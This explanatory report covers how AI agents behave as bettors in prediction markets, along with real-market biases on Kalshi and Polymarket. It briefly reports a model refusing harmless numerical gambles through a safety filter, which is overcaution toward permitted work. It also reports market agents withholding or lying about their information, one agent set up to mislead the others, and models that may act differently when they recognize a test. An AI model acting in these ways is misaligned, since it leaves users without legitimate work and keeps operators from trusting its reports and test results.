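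Part of the pattern in Todasco's pilot may come from timing. Between the first and last rounds, accuracy rose from 75% to 87%, and the average bankroll at the start of a round grew from 1 million to 4.3 million coins. Later bets could therefore be both larger and more accurate even if stakes within a round were unrelated to confidence. The models also never stated probabilities, so the pilot can't show whether their stakes matched the probabilities they would have given.

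An observer also cannot convert the stakes into credences. An agent with log utility and a credence of 0.74 would stake 48% of its bankroll on a single bet at even odds. But in each round of the pilot, a model had to divide its bankroll among 150 bets, and the rules capped each bet at 100,000 coins. An observer can infer from a stake of 500 coins that the model was less sure of that prediction than of others, but not how sure it was.

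### How cautious the models are

Researchers measure attitudes to risk by offering a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, then finding the sure amount at which the choice switches. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) did this with nine recent models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. In their basic game, a model chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which is worth 10 on average. The sure amount rose in steps of one token, so a switching point of 9.5 counts as risk-neutral. Lower values indicate caution, and higher ones indicate a taste for risk.

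Most of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, switched at or near 9.5 when they played for themselves. Claude Opus 5 was slightly cautious at 9.10, and Llama 4 Maverick was slightly risk-seeking at 10.44. OpenAI's full-size models moved toward risk neutrality over time: GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

Five of the nine models played differently when playing for someone else, and all five were most cautious when playing for a human. Kimi K3 fell from 9.60 to 7.76, and Opus 5 from 9.10 to 7.98. An agent may therefore bet less when it regards its bankroll as a customer's money than when it regards the money as its own.

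The amount of money also affected how cautious some models were. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average value, and raised that value from $10 to $10 million. Llama 4 Maverick and the small model Qwen3-8B stayed close to risk-neutral at every amount, while the four frontier models in this test became more cautious as the amount rose. At $10, Sonnet 5, which was neutral with tokens, gave up about 10% of the gamble's average value to avoid the risk, and at $10 million it gave up 24%.

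Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar divide between types of model. They asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between pairs of gambles. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an agent that maximizes expected payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was below 0.5. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

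Ge and colleagues also fitted a formula with a risk parameter, where 1 means neutral, lower values mean cautious and higher values mean risk-seeking. GPT-4.1's value was 0.79 when the prompt stated the probabilities and 1.53 when it listed past payouts. The three frontier reasoning models stayed between 0.81 and 1.01 in both formats. These estimates depend heavily on the formula. For the same human choices, one version gave 0.87 and another gave 0.04, which would mean extreme caution. The division between the two types of model is therefore more reliable than any single estimate.

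### Prompts, reasoning and other tasks

An agent's attitude to risk helps predict its bets only if it stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded the token game in dozens of ways, reversed the order of the options and changed the format of the answer. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed. Opus 5's results shifted by up to 1.46 tokens. The largest shift was between showing it the sure amounts together and showing them one at a time.

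Older models in the GPT family were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt asked them to reason first. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation also brought most models closer to maximizing expected payoff, but asking for a longer mathematical explanation often reversed some of that improvement. The conversational models they tested also changed their choices depending on the order of the gambles and whether the prompt described gains or losses.

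Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the newer models are steady because they calculate the expected value and choose the larger number. The older models usually calculated it too, but more often chose differently because of details in the scenario. If so, risk neutrality is more like a procedure that the model applies when it recognizes the problem than a trait. The calculation was easy in these tests because the probability was always stated as one half, but an agent in a market isn't told the probability.

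Some models' choices may not fit any expected-utility function. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes work by Tak and colleagues, who tested whether models' choices satisfy the axioms required for such a fit. They found widespread violations, but fewer when models used more reasoning.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, asked whether a cautious model stays cautious in a different kind of task. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through unseen wind, assigned urgency levels to patients and divided money among investments. In each task they rated the danger from 0 to 100, and their decisions fell on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. The ratings allowed the researchers to compare how boldly two models acted when both rated the danger the same, so a model that merely underestimated the danger would not count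 as bold.

Most of the models were consistent within a task. At similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7% of the time on average, compared with 80.3% for Grok 4. Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious across all three tasks, while Grok 4 was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. How sharply a model reacted to rising danger varied more from task to task. All the models fell within a fairly narrow part of the range that people covered.

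The rankings agree perfectly only when Grok 4 is left out. With all six models, the order in the drone task correlated only weakly (0.33) with the order in each of the other tasks. The tasks may also measure different things. A pilot who corrects often for wind could be cautious or just bad at steering, and assigning urgency to a patient is almost the same as restating the danger. Since Sun and colleagues did not fit a utility function, their ranking shows which models are bolder but not whether any is bolder than log utility implies.

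Mikaelson and colleagues' realistic scenarios show how a model can look neutral in one test and cautious in another. Most models stayed near neutral in most of the 13 scenarios, while Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash also became strongly cautious in the scenario about a pension fund choosing between two investments, which is probably the closest of the 13 to managing a bankroll.

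### What the estimates mean for prices

Under constant relative risk aversion, the price errs in one direction when γ is below 1 and in the other when γ is above 1. The dollar gambles give a rough estimate of the models' γ. If an agent treats the gamble as its whole bankroll, giving up 5% of the gamble's average value to avoid the risk corresponds to a γ of about 0.4, 15% to about 1.1 and 24% to about 1.9. The table shows what the price would be at each γ if A, with a credence of 0.9, and B, with a credence of 0.5, had equal bankrolls.

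| Model | Value given up, from $10 to $10 million | Implied γ | Price for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% to 8% | 0 to 0.6 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% to 15% | 0.4 to 1.1 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% to 24% | 0.75 to 1.9 | 0.69 to 0.72 |

At small stakes, all four models have a γ below 1, which pulls the price toward 50 cents if their credences are spread evenly around the mean. At very large stakes, the error could disappear or reverse. Two markets could then show different prices for the same credences just because one involves more money. The γ values would be higher if the agent thought of the gamble as only part of its wealth, because a given sacrifice would then imply more caution.

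The price is most sensitive to γ when γ is close to zero, where the tests are least precise. Raising γ from 0 to 0.1 moves the price for A and B from 50 to 56 cents. In the dollar gambles, the same change would move the switching point by only about 1% of the gamble's average value, which the test could miss because the sure amounts were 2.5% apart. A model that looks risk-neutral in such a test could still produce quite different prices from one that is.

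Better agents could make the market price harder to interpret. The strongest models seem to act most consistently on a single credence, but many of them are also nearly risk-neutral, and a market of risk-neutral agents reveals the least about their mean credence.

Mixing models adds another problem, because the less risk-averse agent has more influence on the price. Suppose A and B have equal bankrolls. If A is risk-neutral and B has log utility, the price is 75 cents. If they swap utility functions, it is 50 cents. Someone who knew which two models were trading, but not which held which credence, could not tell whether the price was above or below the mean credence of 0.7.

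An agent's choices between gambles and sure amounts may not predict how much it will stake, though. In Todasco's pilot, risk-neutral models would have staked the maximum of 100,000 coins on their surest predictions, making at least ten such bets in every round and at least 360 in all. The models placed only 170 bets of 40,000 or more. They spread their coins far more widely than risk neutrality predicts, although they were different models from those that Mikaelson and colleagues tested.

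An operator might avoid relying on a model's own attitude to risk. In the coin-toss test, Pal and colleagues told the models to use log utility, and three of the seven sized their bets perfectly. Alternatively, the model could state a probability and ordinary software could calculate the bet. The price would then equal the mean of the stated probabilities, weighted by bankroll, and would be only as informative as they are.

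### From imaginary money to funded accounts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from choices with nothing at stake. Pal and colleagues stated in their prompt that no real money was changing hands. Mikaelson and colleagues cite experiments in which most people were considerably more cautious with real money than in hypothetical choices, so real and hypothetical choices are not interchangeable even for humans.

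It isn't clear what would make the stakes real for a model. Mikaelson and colleagues told some models that their tokens would determine how much computing power they received, how strongly their behavior would be steered toward helpfulness, or how much money a person got. Of the 20 reliable changes that followed, 18 were toward caution. This suggests that funded agents might have a higher γ than agents in a token game. But the consequences existed only in the prompt, and Mikaelson and colleagues do not know whether the models believed them. Models can also sometimes recognize a test and may behave differently outside it.

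Some agents may not bet at all, in which case their credences have no effect on the market price. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many of Mikaelson and colleagues' questions that they left it out of the main analysis. It refused every time when playing for itself, and up to a third of the time in one set of purely numerical gambles. A safety filter caused the refusals without giving a reason.

A funded agent also makes many linked decisions, since it has to estimate the probability itself, track its bankroll and decide when to trade. In three of the nine betting runs in Todasco's pilot, the model staked slightly more than it had. Such mistakes could cause an agent with good forecasts to lose money, and records of real trading can reveal this.

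## Laboratory markets made of AI agents

An agent tested alone only has to compare a bet with its own credence. In a market, it can also learn from the price, because other agents' trades reflect information it lacks. Three experiments from 2026 put language models in markets where the researchers knew the right answer or the true probability, so they could measure how far the price was from it.

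### Three agents with part of the answer each

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, by the economist Spyros Galanis, tests whether agents can combine their private information by trading. Three agents bet on whether a fictional company's profits will exceed 1 million. The answer depends on three facts: whether the company's sales exceeded 1 million in country A, in country B and in country C. Each fact is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others. All the agents know the rule connecting the facts to the answer and which facts each agent can see.

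The agents take turns trading in a fixed order in an LMSR market with b = 100 and contracts that pay £1. Each starts with £1,000, which is ample because moving the price from 0.5 to 0.75 costs only £69. The four versions of the puzzle differ in their rules and in what the agents see. The table shows the credences a rational agent would hold before learning anything from the others.

| Version | Each agent sees | The event happens if | The facts | Credences before trading | Correct price |
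|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75 each | 1 |
| Medium | One fact | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0 |
| Hard | One fact | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25 each | 1 |
| Very Hard | Two facts | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.5 each | 0 |

The correct price here is the pooled posterior, because the three agents' combined information settles whether the event will happen. This price never equals their mean initial credence. In the Hard version, every agent initially thinks the event is unlikely, although together they have proof that it will happen.

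Even the Very Hard version takes only one turn per agent if every agent moves the price to its credence and knows that the others do too. Agent 1 sees that B and C are both yes. The event then happens only if A is no, so agent 1 has a credence of 0.5 and moves the price to 0.5. If B and C had both been no, agent 1 would have known that the event could not happen and moved the price to 0. Everyone can therefore conclude from the price of 0.5 that B and C are not both no.

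Agent 2 sees that A and C are yes. The event then happens only if B is no, so the agent's credence is also 0.5 and it leaves the price alone. Agent 3 cannot see C, but it can work out that if C were no, B would have to be yes, and agent 2, who can see A, would have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. Agent 2 left the price alone, so C must be yes. Agent 3 can see that A and B are also yes, so it knows all three are yes and moves the price to 0.

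The puzzle is a version of a well-known one in which people can see every face but their own and must work out whether theirs is dirty. The models described the well-known puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but none seemed to recognize it in the market.

### Why rational traders should find the answer

Agents might bluff instead of moving the price to their credences. A 2012 theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky covers this case if the contract is separable.

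A contract is not separable if its price can get stuck. This happens when, for some starting beliefs, every agent's expected value for the contract equals the same price whatever that agent has seen, even though the contract's actual value is still uncertain. Neyman's bet on whether two agents' random bits differ is not separable, because at a price of 0.5 neither agent has a reason to trade, whatever its own bit is.

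If the contract is separable, some agent can always expect to profit by moving a stuck price. Ostrovsky proved that the price then converges to the contract's true value in every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no agent could gain by changing only its own), for any opening price and any shared starting beliefs.

Ostrovsky also gives a test for separability. For each price between 0 and 1, there must be a way to assign a number to each thing an agent might see so that the agents' numbers have a positive sum when the event happens and a negative sum when it doesn't. In the Easy version, assigning 1 to a yes and −1 to a no works. For the Very Hard version, Galanis assigns −1 to an agent that sees two yeses, 4 to one that sees one of each and −10 to one that sees two noes. The totals are −3 if all three facts are yes, 7 if two are, −2 if one is and −30 if none is, so only the case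 with exactly two yeses is positive.

No numbers work for the two random bits. The total would have to be negative when the bits match and positive when they differ. But the two matching cases together use each of the four numbers once, and so do the two differing cases. The two matching totals must therefore have the same sum as the two differing totals, which is impossible if the first two are negative and the other two are positive.

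All four versions of Galanis's puzzle pass the test, so the theorem predicts that difficulty will make no difference. But the theorem assumes fully rational agents and unlimited turns, and these markets lasted three, six or nine turns.

### What the markets did

In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models, ranging from the small open model gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the twelve teams had three copies of one model, and the other four were mixed. The median price of the right answer was almost 1 in the Easy and Medium versions, 0.73 in the Hard version and 0.50 in the Very Hard version. Galanis compares this decline with experiments on people, who rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

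Some prices were much worse than the medians. Across all the markets, the average squared error was 0.266, which is worse than the 0.25 an operator would have scored by ignoring the agents and always quoting 0.5. Each version also used only one set of facts, so a team that tended to buy "yes" whatever it knew would look accurate in the Hard version and wrong in the Very Hard one. This seems to have happened with the weakest teams, whose prices drifted toward 0.75 in both.

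Several changes that should not matter in theory had no clear effect on average. Markets were about as accurate when the prompt told agents to maximize their profit over all their turns as when it told them to consider only the current one. Allowing public comments or running the market for longer made no detectable difference. The experiment could detect fairly small effects of comments, but only larger effects of the prompt and the market's length. The opening price had no clear effect on average, although in the Very Hard version the worst markets were worse when the opening price was closer to the truth.

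The result for comments is surprising, because the agents could have solved every version by telling one another what they had seen, but often they did not. Private notes averaged 83.5 words and public comments 40, a gap that Galanis calls information hoarding. The shorter comments could be summaries, but in the one market that Galanis prints in detail, the agents did hold back. All three wrote publicly that the company's prospects were better than the price implied, and none mentioned the fact it had seen.

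Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each comment revealed the agent's information, withheld it or lied about it. Markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, and agents were most open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where rounds 3 and 6 were not the last. Agents 1 and 2 did not become clearly more open on their last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. Galanis concludes that the models were following a rule of thumb about which round it was, not planning ahead.

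In another 1,728 markets, the same models received a summary of the earlier results, including which trading positions had been most profitable. Accuracy did not improve, but the agents became more secretive, perhaps because they had read in the summary that public comments had no effect on accuracy.

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models solved the Medium version every time. In the Easy version, they brought the price within 0.1 of the truth in 81% of markets, up from 69% for the January teams. Results in the Hard version improved less, from 44% to 51%. In the Very Hard version, the newer models were right no more often than the January teams, but they made a different kind of error.

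| Final price in the Very Hard version | All January teams | Four most capable January teams | April models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the truth | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Within 0.1 of 0.5 | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| More than 0.9 from the truth | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Anything else | 13.4% | 12.5% | 6.9% |

If every agent in the Very Hard version worked out its own credence correctly, traded on it and learned nothing from the others, the price would be near 0.5 and would equal the agents' mean credence. The newer models' markets may therefore be a good measure of what the agents believe, even though someone who wants the answer to the question learns nothing from them.

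### Bad reasoning or bad trading

That interpretation is hard to confirm, because the experiment did not record credences systematically. Each agent receives instructions to work out its belief, but the reply form has no field for stating it as a number. Some agents give a number in their notes, but Galanis does not compare these numbers with the agents' trades.

The printed market shows how far the price can be from an agent's belief. It used the Easy version and opened at 0.5. Agent 1 correctly worked out that its credence was 0.75, so it should have bought about 110 contracts. Instead it bought 534, pushed the price to about 0.995 and wrote that this was still below its belief. By its own credence, that purchase had an expected loss of £65, whereas the right trade had an expected profit of £13. On its next turn the price was practically 1 and agent 1 still gave its belief as 0.75, but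 it kept its contracts when it should have sold. The price was nevertheless correct, since the event did happen.

The prompt may have contributed to this mistake. To spare the models arithmetic, it lists how the price would respond to orders of 1, 5, 10 and 20 contracts, and then to orders for a quarter, half, three quarters and all of what the agent can afford. For an agent with £1,000 at a price of 0.5, a quarter of what it can afford is about 267 contracts. The first four orders would take the price to at most 0.55 and the rest would take it to at least 0.94, so an agent that picked from the list could not end up near 0.75.

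The Medium version gives stronger evidence that agents sometimes failed at something simpler than reading prices. Agent 3 always trades last and knows that one fact is no, which means the event cannot happen. It could push the "yes" price down to 0.1 for at most £230. Yet in 9% of the January markets where each agent had one turn, the final price of the right answer was practically zero. Agent 3 must have misunderstood the rule, bought the wrong contract or failed to act on what it knew.

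None of the April markets had this problem, so the newer models' errors in the Very Hard version look more like a failure to learn from other agents' trades. Their errors in the Hard version could involve both kinds of failure. In 19% of those markets, the price ended below 0.1 when the right price was 1. Suppose agent 1 has a credence of 0.25 but buys too many "no" contracts and pushes the price to 0.06. Agent 2 could reasonably but wrongly conclude that agent 1 had seen a no, and push the price to 0. Without a record of each agent's credence, it isn't possible to say how often this happened.

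### When it pays to keep quiet

A competent agent that will trade again may also do better by hiding what it knows. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) studies the simplest case, in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again.

A two-agent version of Galanis's Hard puzzle shows the problem. The event happens only if two facts are both yes. Alice sees one fact and Bob sees the other, and the price opens at 0.25 with b = 100. Alice's fact is yes, so her credence is 0.5. If she honestly moves the price to 0.5, Bob can work out her fact, combine it with his own and move the price to 0 or 1. Alice then has nothing left to earn on her second turn.

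Suppose Alice does nothing instead, and Bob takes the unchanged price to mean that she knows nothing. He moves the price to 0.5 if his fact is yes and to 0 if it is no. If he moves it to 0.5, Alice knows that both facts are yes, and she profits by moving the price to 1.

| Alice's first turn | Alice's expected profit | Bob's expected profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the price to her credence | £14.40 | £69.30 | £83.70 |
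| Does nothing | £34.70 | £49.00 | £83.70 |

The total is the same because an LMSR's payout depends only on the opening price, the final price and the outcome, and Alice's last trade brings the price to the right answer either way. Ban proves that Alice therefore maximizes her own profit by minimizing Bob's. She should be honest at once only if that leaves Bob less to earn.

If Alice and Bob have independent evidence about the same outcome, Alice's trade already puts some of what Bob would have added into the price, and under an LMSR her best strategy is to reveal everything immediately. Traders have an incentive to wait when two pieces of information are worth more together than separately, as in the puzzle. In Ban's example, each signal is a hidden number plus or minus the same unknown error, so anyone who sees one signal of each kind can average them to get the exact number. An expert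 who receives one signal on Sunday and the other on Tuesday should say nothing on Sunday, because the public will receive its own signal on Monday and might combine the two and find the number first.

This is consistent with Ostrovsky's theorem, which is about the price's final value, not how soon the price reaches it. Bob might also learn to treat silence as a clue. But an operator who reads the price halfway through could see 0.25 when Alice's credence is 0.5.

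Strategic silence probably doesn't explain the failures in Galanis's markets. In a three-round market, each agent trades only once and has no reason to wait, yet the Very Hard markets were no more accurate with three rounds than with six or nine. Agents that plan better might behave differently.

Ban compares three ways to discourage waiting. An operator could pay every agent according to the final forecast, which makes honesty safe but also pays agents that contribute nothing. It could pay each agent only for its worst-scoring trade, so that trading twice never helps, but then agents would wait for the best moment to trade and might not reveal what they learned afterward. Ban prefers to shrink the rewards over time. If they shrink fast enough, agents do best by immediately revealing what they know, except in cases like the Sunday example, where two signals together reveal the answer exactly.

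### Copies that make the same mistakes

Galanis gave his agents different information. Agents in a real market may have much the same information and reason similarly, especially if they are copies of one model. Begin and colleagues measured how much using ten copies adds over using one.

Begin and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. It answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Ten copies of the model traded on each question in an LMSR market. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of 0.70, and usually nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong.

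A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into an effective number of independent forecasters. If N forecasters' errors all have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The average of n independent forecasters has an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With N = 10 and ρ = 0.70, n is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more copies barely raises n, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.43. The formula describes a simple average of errors, not an LMSR price, so it is only a rough guide to what a market gains from more agents.

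Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, a late stage in which a model learns to favor the kinds of answers that people or other models rated more highly. They compared versions of the same model before and after this stage.

| Model | Error correlation (accuracy) before | Error correlation (accuracy) after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 (64%) | 0.80 (67%) |
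| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 (68%) | 0.75 (78%) |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 (54%) | 0.64 (59%) |

The Princeton result is the weakest evidence because that model was close to guessing before preference training, and random guesses are uncorrelated. The Tulu results don't have this problem, and they show a clear increase in correlation at both sizes.

The increase, however, was in the correlation between copies of the same model, so the comparison doesn't show that preference training makes different models more alike. A model that always gave the same answer to a question would have a correlation of 1 with its copies, regardless of how good its answers were. Part of the effect may therefore be that preference training makes a model answer more consistently. Sampling answers more randomly lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss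 of accuracy.

Different models make many of the same mistakes, but fewer than copies of the same model do. Across four families of small models, the average correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies and 0.40 for models from different families. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, and mixing Llama with Qwen raised that number to about 2.3. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, worked almost as well, lowering the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

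Begin and colleagues also claim that the market did worse than a single agent, but the evidence is weak. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time (margin of error 5.2 points) and the single agent 70.2% (margin of error 1.7 points), so the ranges overlap. A market in which one of the ten agents tried to mislead the others also scored 67.6%, and two other runs with ten honest copies scored 68.0% and 70.4%. A safer conclusion is that adding nine copies made no measurable difference.

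The agents did not decide how much to bet, either. Each copy stated its confidence, and if this was above the price, a program bet a share of the copy's money equal to the difference. At a price of 0.5, that is half of what a Kelly bettor would stake. The copies nearly always said they were 90% to 100% confident, but were right only about 70% of the time. The experiment therefore tests how a fixed rule combines overconfident statements, and gives little evidence about how language models trade.

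A price can measure agents' beliefs accurately even when their errors are correlated. If ten copies of an agent each have a credence of 0.7 and trade at 70 cents, the price equals their mean credence. But their agreement shouldn't be counted as ten separate pieces of evidence. Suppose ten forecasters are each right 70% of the time on questions with two equally likely answers, and all ten choose the same answer. The odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1 if their errors are independent, but only 7 to 3 if they are copies that always answer alike. An onlooker can't tell which case applies from the price or the number of accounts.

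### Agents that stay out of the market

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, by the economist Caleb Maresca, shows how easily agents can decide not to trade. In its main experiment, ten copies of GPT-5.2, each with $10,000, traded with one another in a double auction on an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. The agents did not know the probability, but each saw 200 random draws with that same probability, enough to make a good estimate. Each agent reported its estimate in every round along with its orders.

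The prompts told half of the agents that they had a high tolerance for risk and the other half that they had a medium tolerance. Pilot runs had also included agents with a low tolerance, which put most or all of their money into the investments that the experiment offered outside the market. They rarely traded, so their estimates had almost no effect on the pilot prices. Maresca left them out of the main experiment.

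When some agents don't bet, the price can be distorted even if those that do trade report their credences perfectly. Suppose agents A and B, with credences of 0.9 and 0.5, trade at 70 cents. If a third agent has a credence of 0.2 but is too cautious to bet, the price stays at 70 cents, while the mean credence of all three is 0.53. In Maresca's pilot all the agents had equally good information, so leaving some out probably did little harm. The price would be misleading if the more cautious agents also tended to have lower credences.

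Agents may also stay out of the market because their money can earn more elsewhere. In one version of the experiment, the event was two years away and a safe investment paid 8% over that time. One agent saw 12 successes in its 200 draws and estimated the probability at 6.4%. If contracts earn no interest, a risk-neutral agent with this estimate should buy "yes" only below about 6.0 cents, where it expects to earn more than 8%. It should buy "no" only below 86.6 cents, which corresponds to a "yes" price above 13.4 cents. When the "yes" price is between 6.0 and 13.4 cents, the safe investment is better, so the agent has no financial reason to trade even if the price is twice its estimate.

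Maresca ran 100 markets for each combination of a short or long wait, with or without 8% interest on contracts held for two years. (Interest made almost no difference when the wait was four days.)

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Gap between price and mean stated probability | 1.6 points | 2.3 points | 1.7 points |
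| Gap between price and true probability | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |

The long wait drove most of the money out of the market but had a much smaller effect on the price. An economic model had predicted that the wait would move the price about 6 points toward 50 cents, but the price error grew by only 0.7 points. Paying interest removed most of this increase and brought most of the money back. So even a market that attracts only a sixth of its agents' wealth can have a price close to their average estimate.

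This was an easy test, however, because the agents hardly disagreed. If each had stated the probability that its own draws implied, a typical agent would have been about 1.2 points from the group's average. The price was further from that average in all three cases, so asking one agent at random might have been a better way to learn what the group thought than looking at the price. An error of 2.3 points is also large when the true probability is 5%, since it is nearly half of that probability.

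The agents that remained also did not influence the price equally. During the two-year markets without interest, those with a high tolerance for risk held up to about half of their wealth in contracts, while those with a medium tolerance held less than a fifth. A sentence about risk in each agent's prompt therefore partly determined how much its estimate affected the price. Maresca could check for such effects because every agent stated a probability in each round, whether or not it traded.

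## The favorite-longshot bias in real-money markets

An experimenter can set the true probability of an event in a laboratory market, but nobody knows it on a real exchange. Researchers therefore group many contracts by price and compare each price with the share of contracts at that price that paid. If 5-cent contracts pay only 3% of the time and 95-cent contracts pay 97% of the time, the market has a favorite-longshot bias.

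The gap is 2 cents on both sides, but it is a much larger share of the cheap contract's price. The buyer of that contract pays 5 cents and gets back 3 on average, a loss of 40%. The buyer on the other side pays 95 cents and gets back 97 on average, a gain of 2.1%.

### Kalshi

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, measured the bias on Kalshi from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. They used 46,282 contracts, each with at least $1,000 of trading. For each contract they took the last price before the market closed, and prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days before that. Counting the "yes" and "no" sides separately gave 313,972 prices.

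Contracts with higher prices paid out more often, but buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. The average return before fees was −20%. It can be negative even though one trader's loss before fees is another's gain, because the average counts every contract equally, whatever it cost. In the example above, one side loses 40% and the other gains 2.1%, so the average return is −19%.

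Heavier trading did not remove the bias, which was about as strong in the busiest fifth of markets as in most of the others. It may be fading, since the estimate for early 2025 was less than half the estimate for 2024.

Every trade on Kalshi matches a maker, who posts an offer, with a taker, who accepts it. Takers lost 31.5% on average and makers lost 9.6%. Takers bought more of the cheapest contracts, and only takers paid fees at the time.

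### A model with slightly wrong beliefs

Bürgi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which each trader wants to buy one contract and cares only about expected profit. A trader can accept the best available offer immediately, or post an offer at a price more favorable to themselves and risk that no one accepts it.

In one example, a trader could buy "yes" on a US inflation contract immediately for 32 cents, or offer 28 cents and wait. Suppose a posted offer has a 60% chance of being accepted. After Kalshi's fee, buying at 32 cents is better only if the trader's credence is above about 42%. A trader with a credence between 28% and 42% does better to wait. Traders who buy immediately (takers) therefore have more extreme credences than those who post offers and wait (makers), and they pay more.

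Disagreement alone does not fit the data. If traders' credences are right on average, the model predicts that makers will always profit, and that they will profit most on cheap contracts. In reality, makers lost money on cheap contracts. Bürgi and colleagues therefore let the average credence lean toward one half:

average credence = true probability + β × (0.5 − true probability)

The best fits had β between 0.06 and 0.12. Bürgi and colleagues chose 0.09, at which traders give an event with a true probability of 5% an average credence of about 9%. They conclude that a modest misjudgment is enough to produce very large losses.

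However, the model assumes that traders' credences are equally spread out whatever the true probability. With the chosen settings, about a fifth of traders would assign a negative probability to an event whose true chance is 5%. Bürgi and colleagues say that these traders don't distort the results, because they act like anyone else with an extreme view. But the fixed spread is also why the model without misjudgment predicts the highest profits for makers on cheap contracts. A model in which people disagree less about very unlikely events might need a different amount of misjudgment.

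### Opposite signs from the same trades on Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades on Polymarket from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if held until the market settled, and averaged the returns in three ways.

| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents | 95% interval | Return at 90 cents or more |
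|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.8% |
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.3% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.4% |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Suppose purchases at low prices lose 20% on each of the nine contracts in one event and gain 30% on the only contract in another. The average return is −15% across the ten contracts but +5% across the two events. If 95% of the money went into the first event, the return per dollar is −17.5%.

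Polymarket has the same structure. Longshot returns tended to be worse in events with many contracts, which pulls down the average by contract, and in events that attracted more longshot money, which pulls down the average by dollar. Longshots therefore did not lose money in a typical event, although a typical dollar spent on them did lose money.

Traders spent $273.6 million on longshots, at an average price of 1.17 cents, and lost about $53 million, but the interval for that loss includes zero. If $1 million of the losing purchases at 1 cent had won, they would have paid $100 million and turned the total loss into a gain. A few surprising results in popular events could therefore determine whether traders gained or lost overall, even with hundreds of millions of trades.

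Averaged by contract, longshots lost 6.3%, yet they paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Both can be true because the same error in cents is a larger percentage of a lower price. If a 1-cent contract pays out 0.5% of the time and an 8-cent contract pays out 9% of the time, their returns are −50% and +12.5%. The average return is about −19%, even though the contracts are underpriced by an average of a quarter of a cent. Someone correcting a price needs the error in cents, since the percentage loss can be misleading.

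In crypto and politics, longshots lost and favorites gained whether Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted by contract or by dollar. In sports, longshots gained 2.4% by contract and 18.1% by dollar, but both intervals include zero, and the dollar interval runs from −75% to +111%. Sports favorites lost 0.23% by contract, with a narrow interval, which is better evidence that sports differ from crypto and politics. Weather longshots lost 25% by contract but gained 25% by dollar.

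### How the bias changes toward settlement

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to measure how the bias depends on the subject and the time left. Le fitted the equation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

If a is zero, a slope b of 1 means prices match frequencies. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50 cents, as in the favorite-longshot bias, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The table gives some slopes for Kalshi.

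| Subject | Last hour | 12 to 24 hours | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
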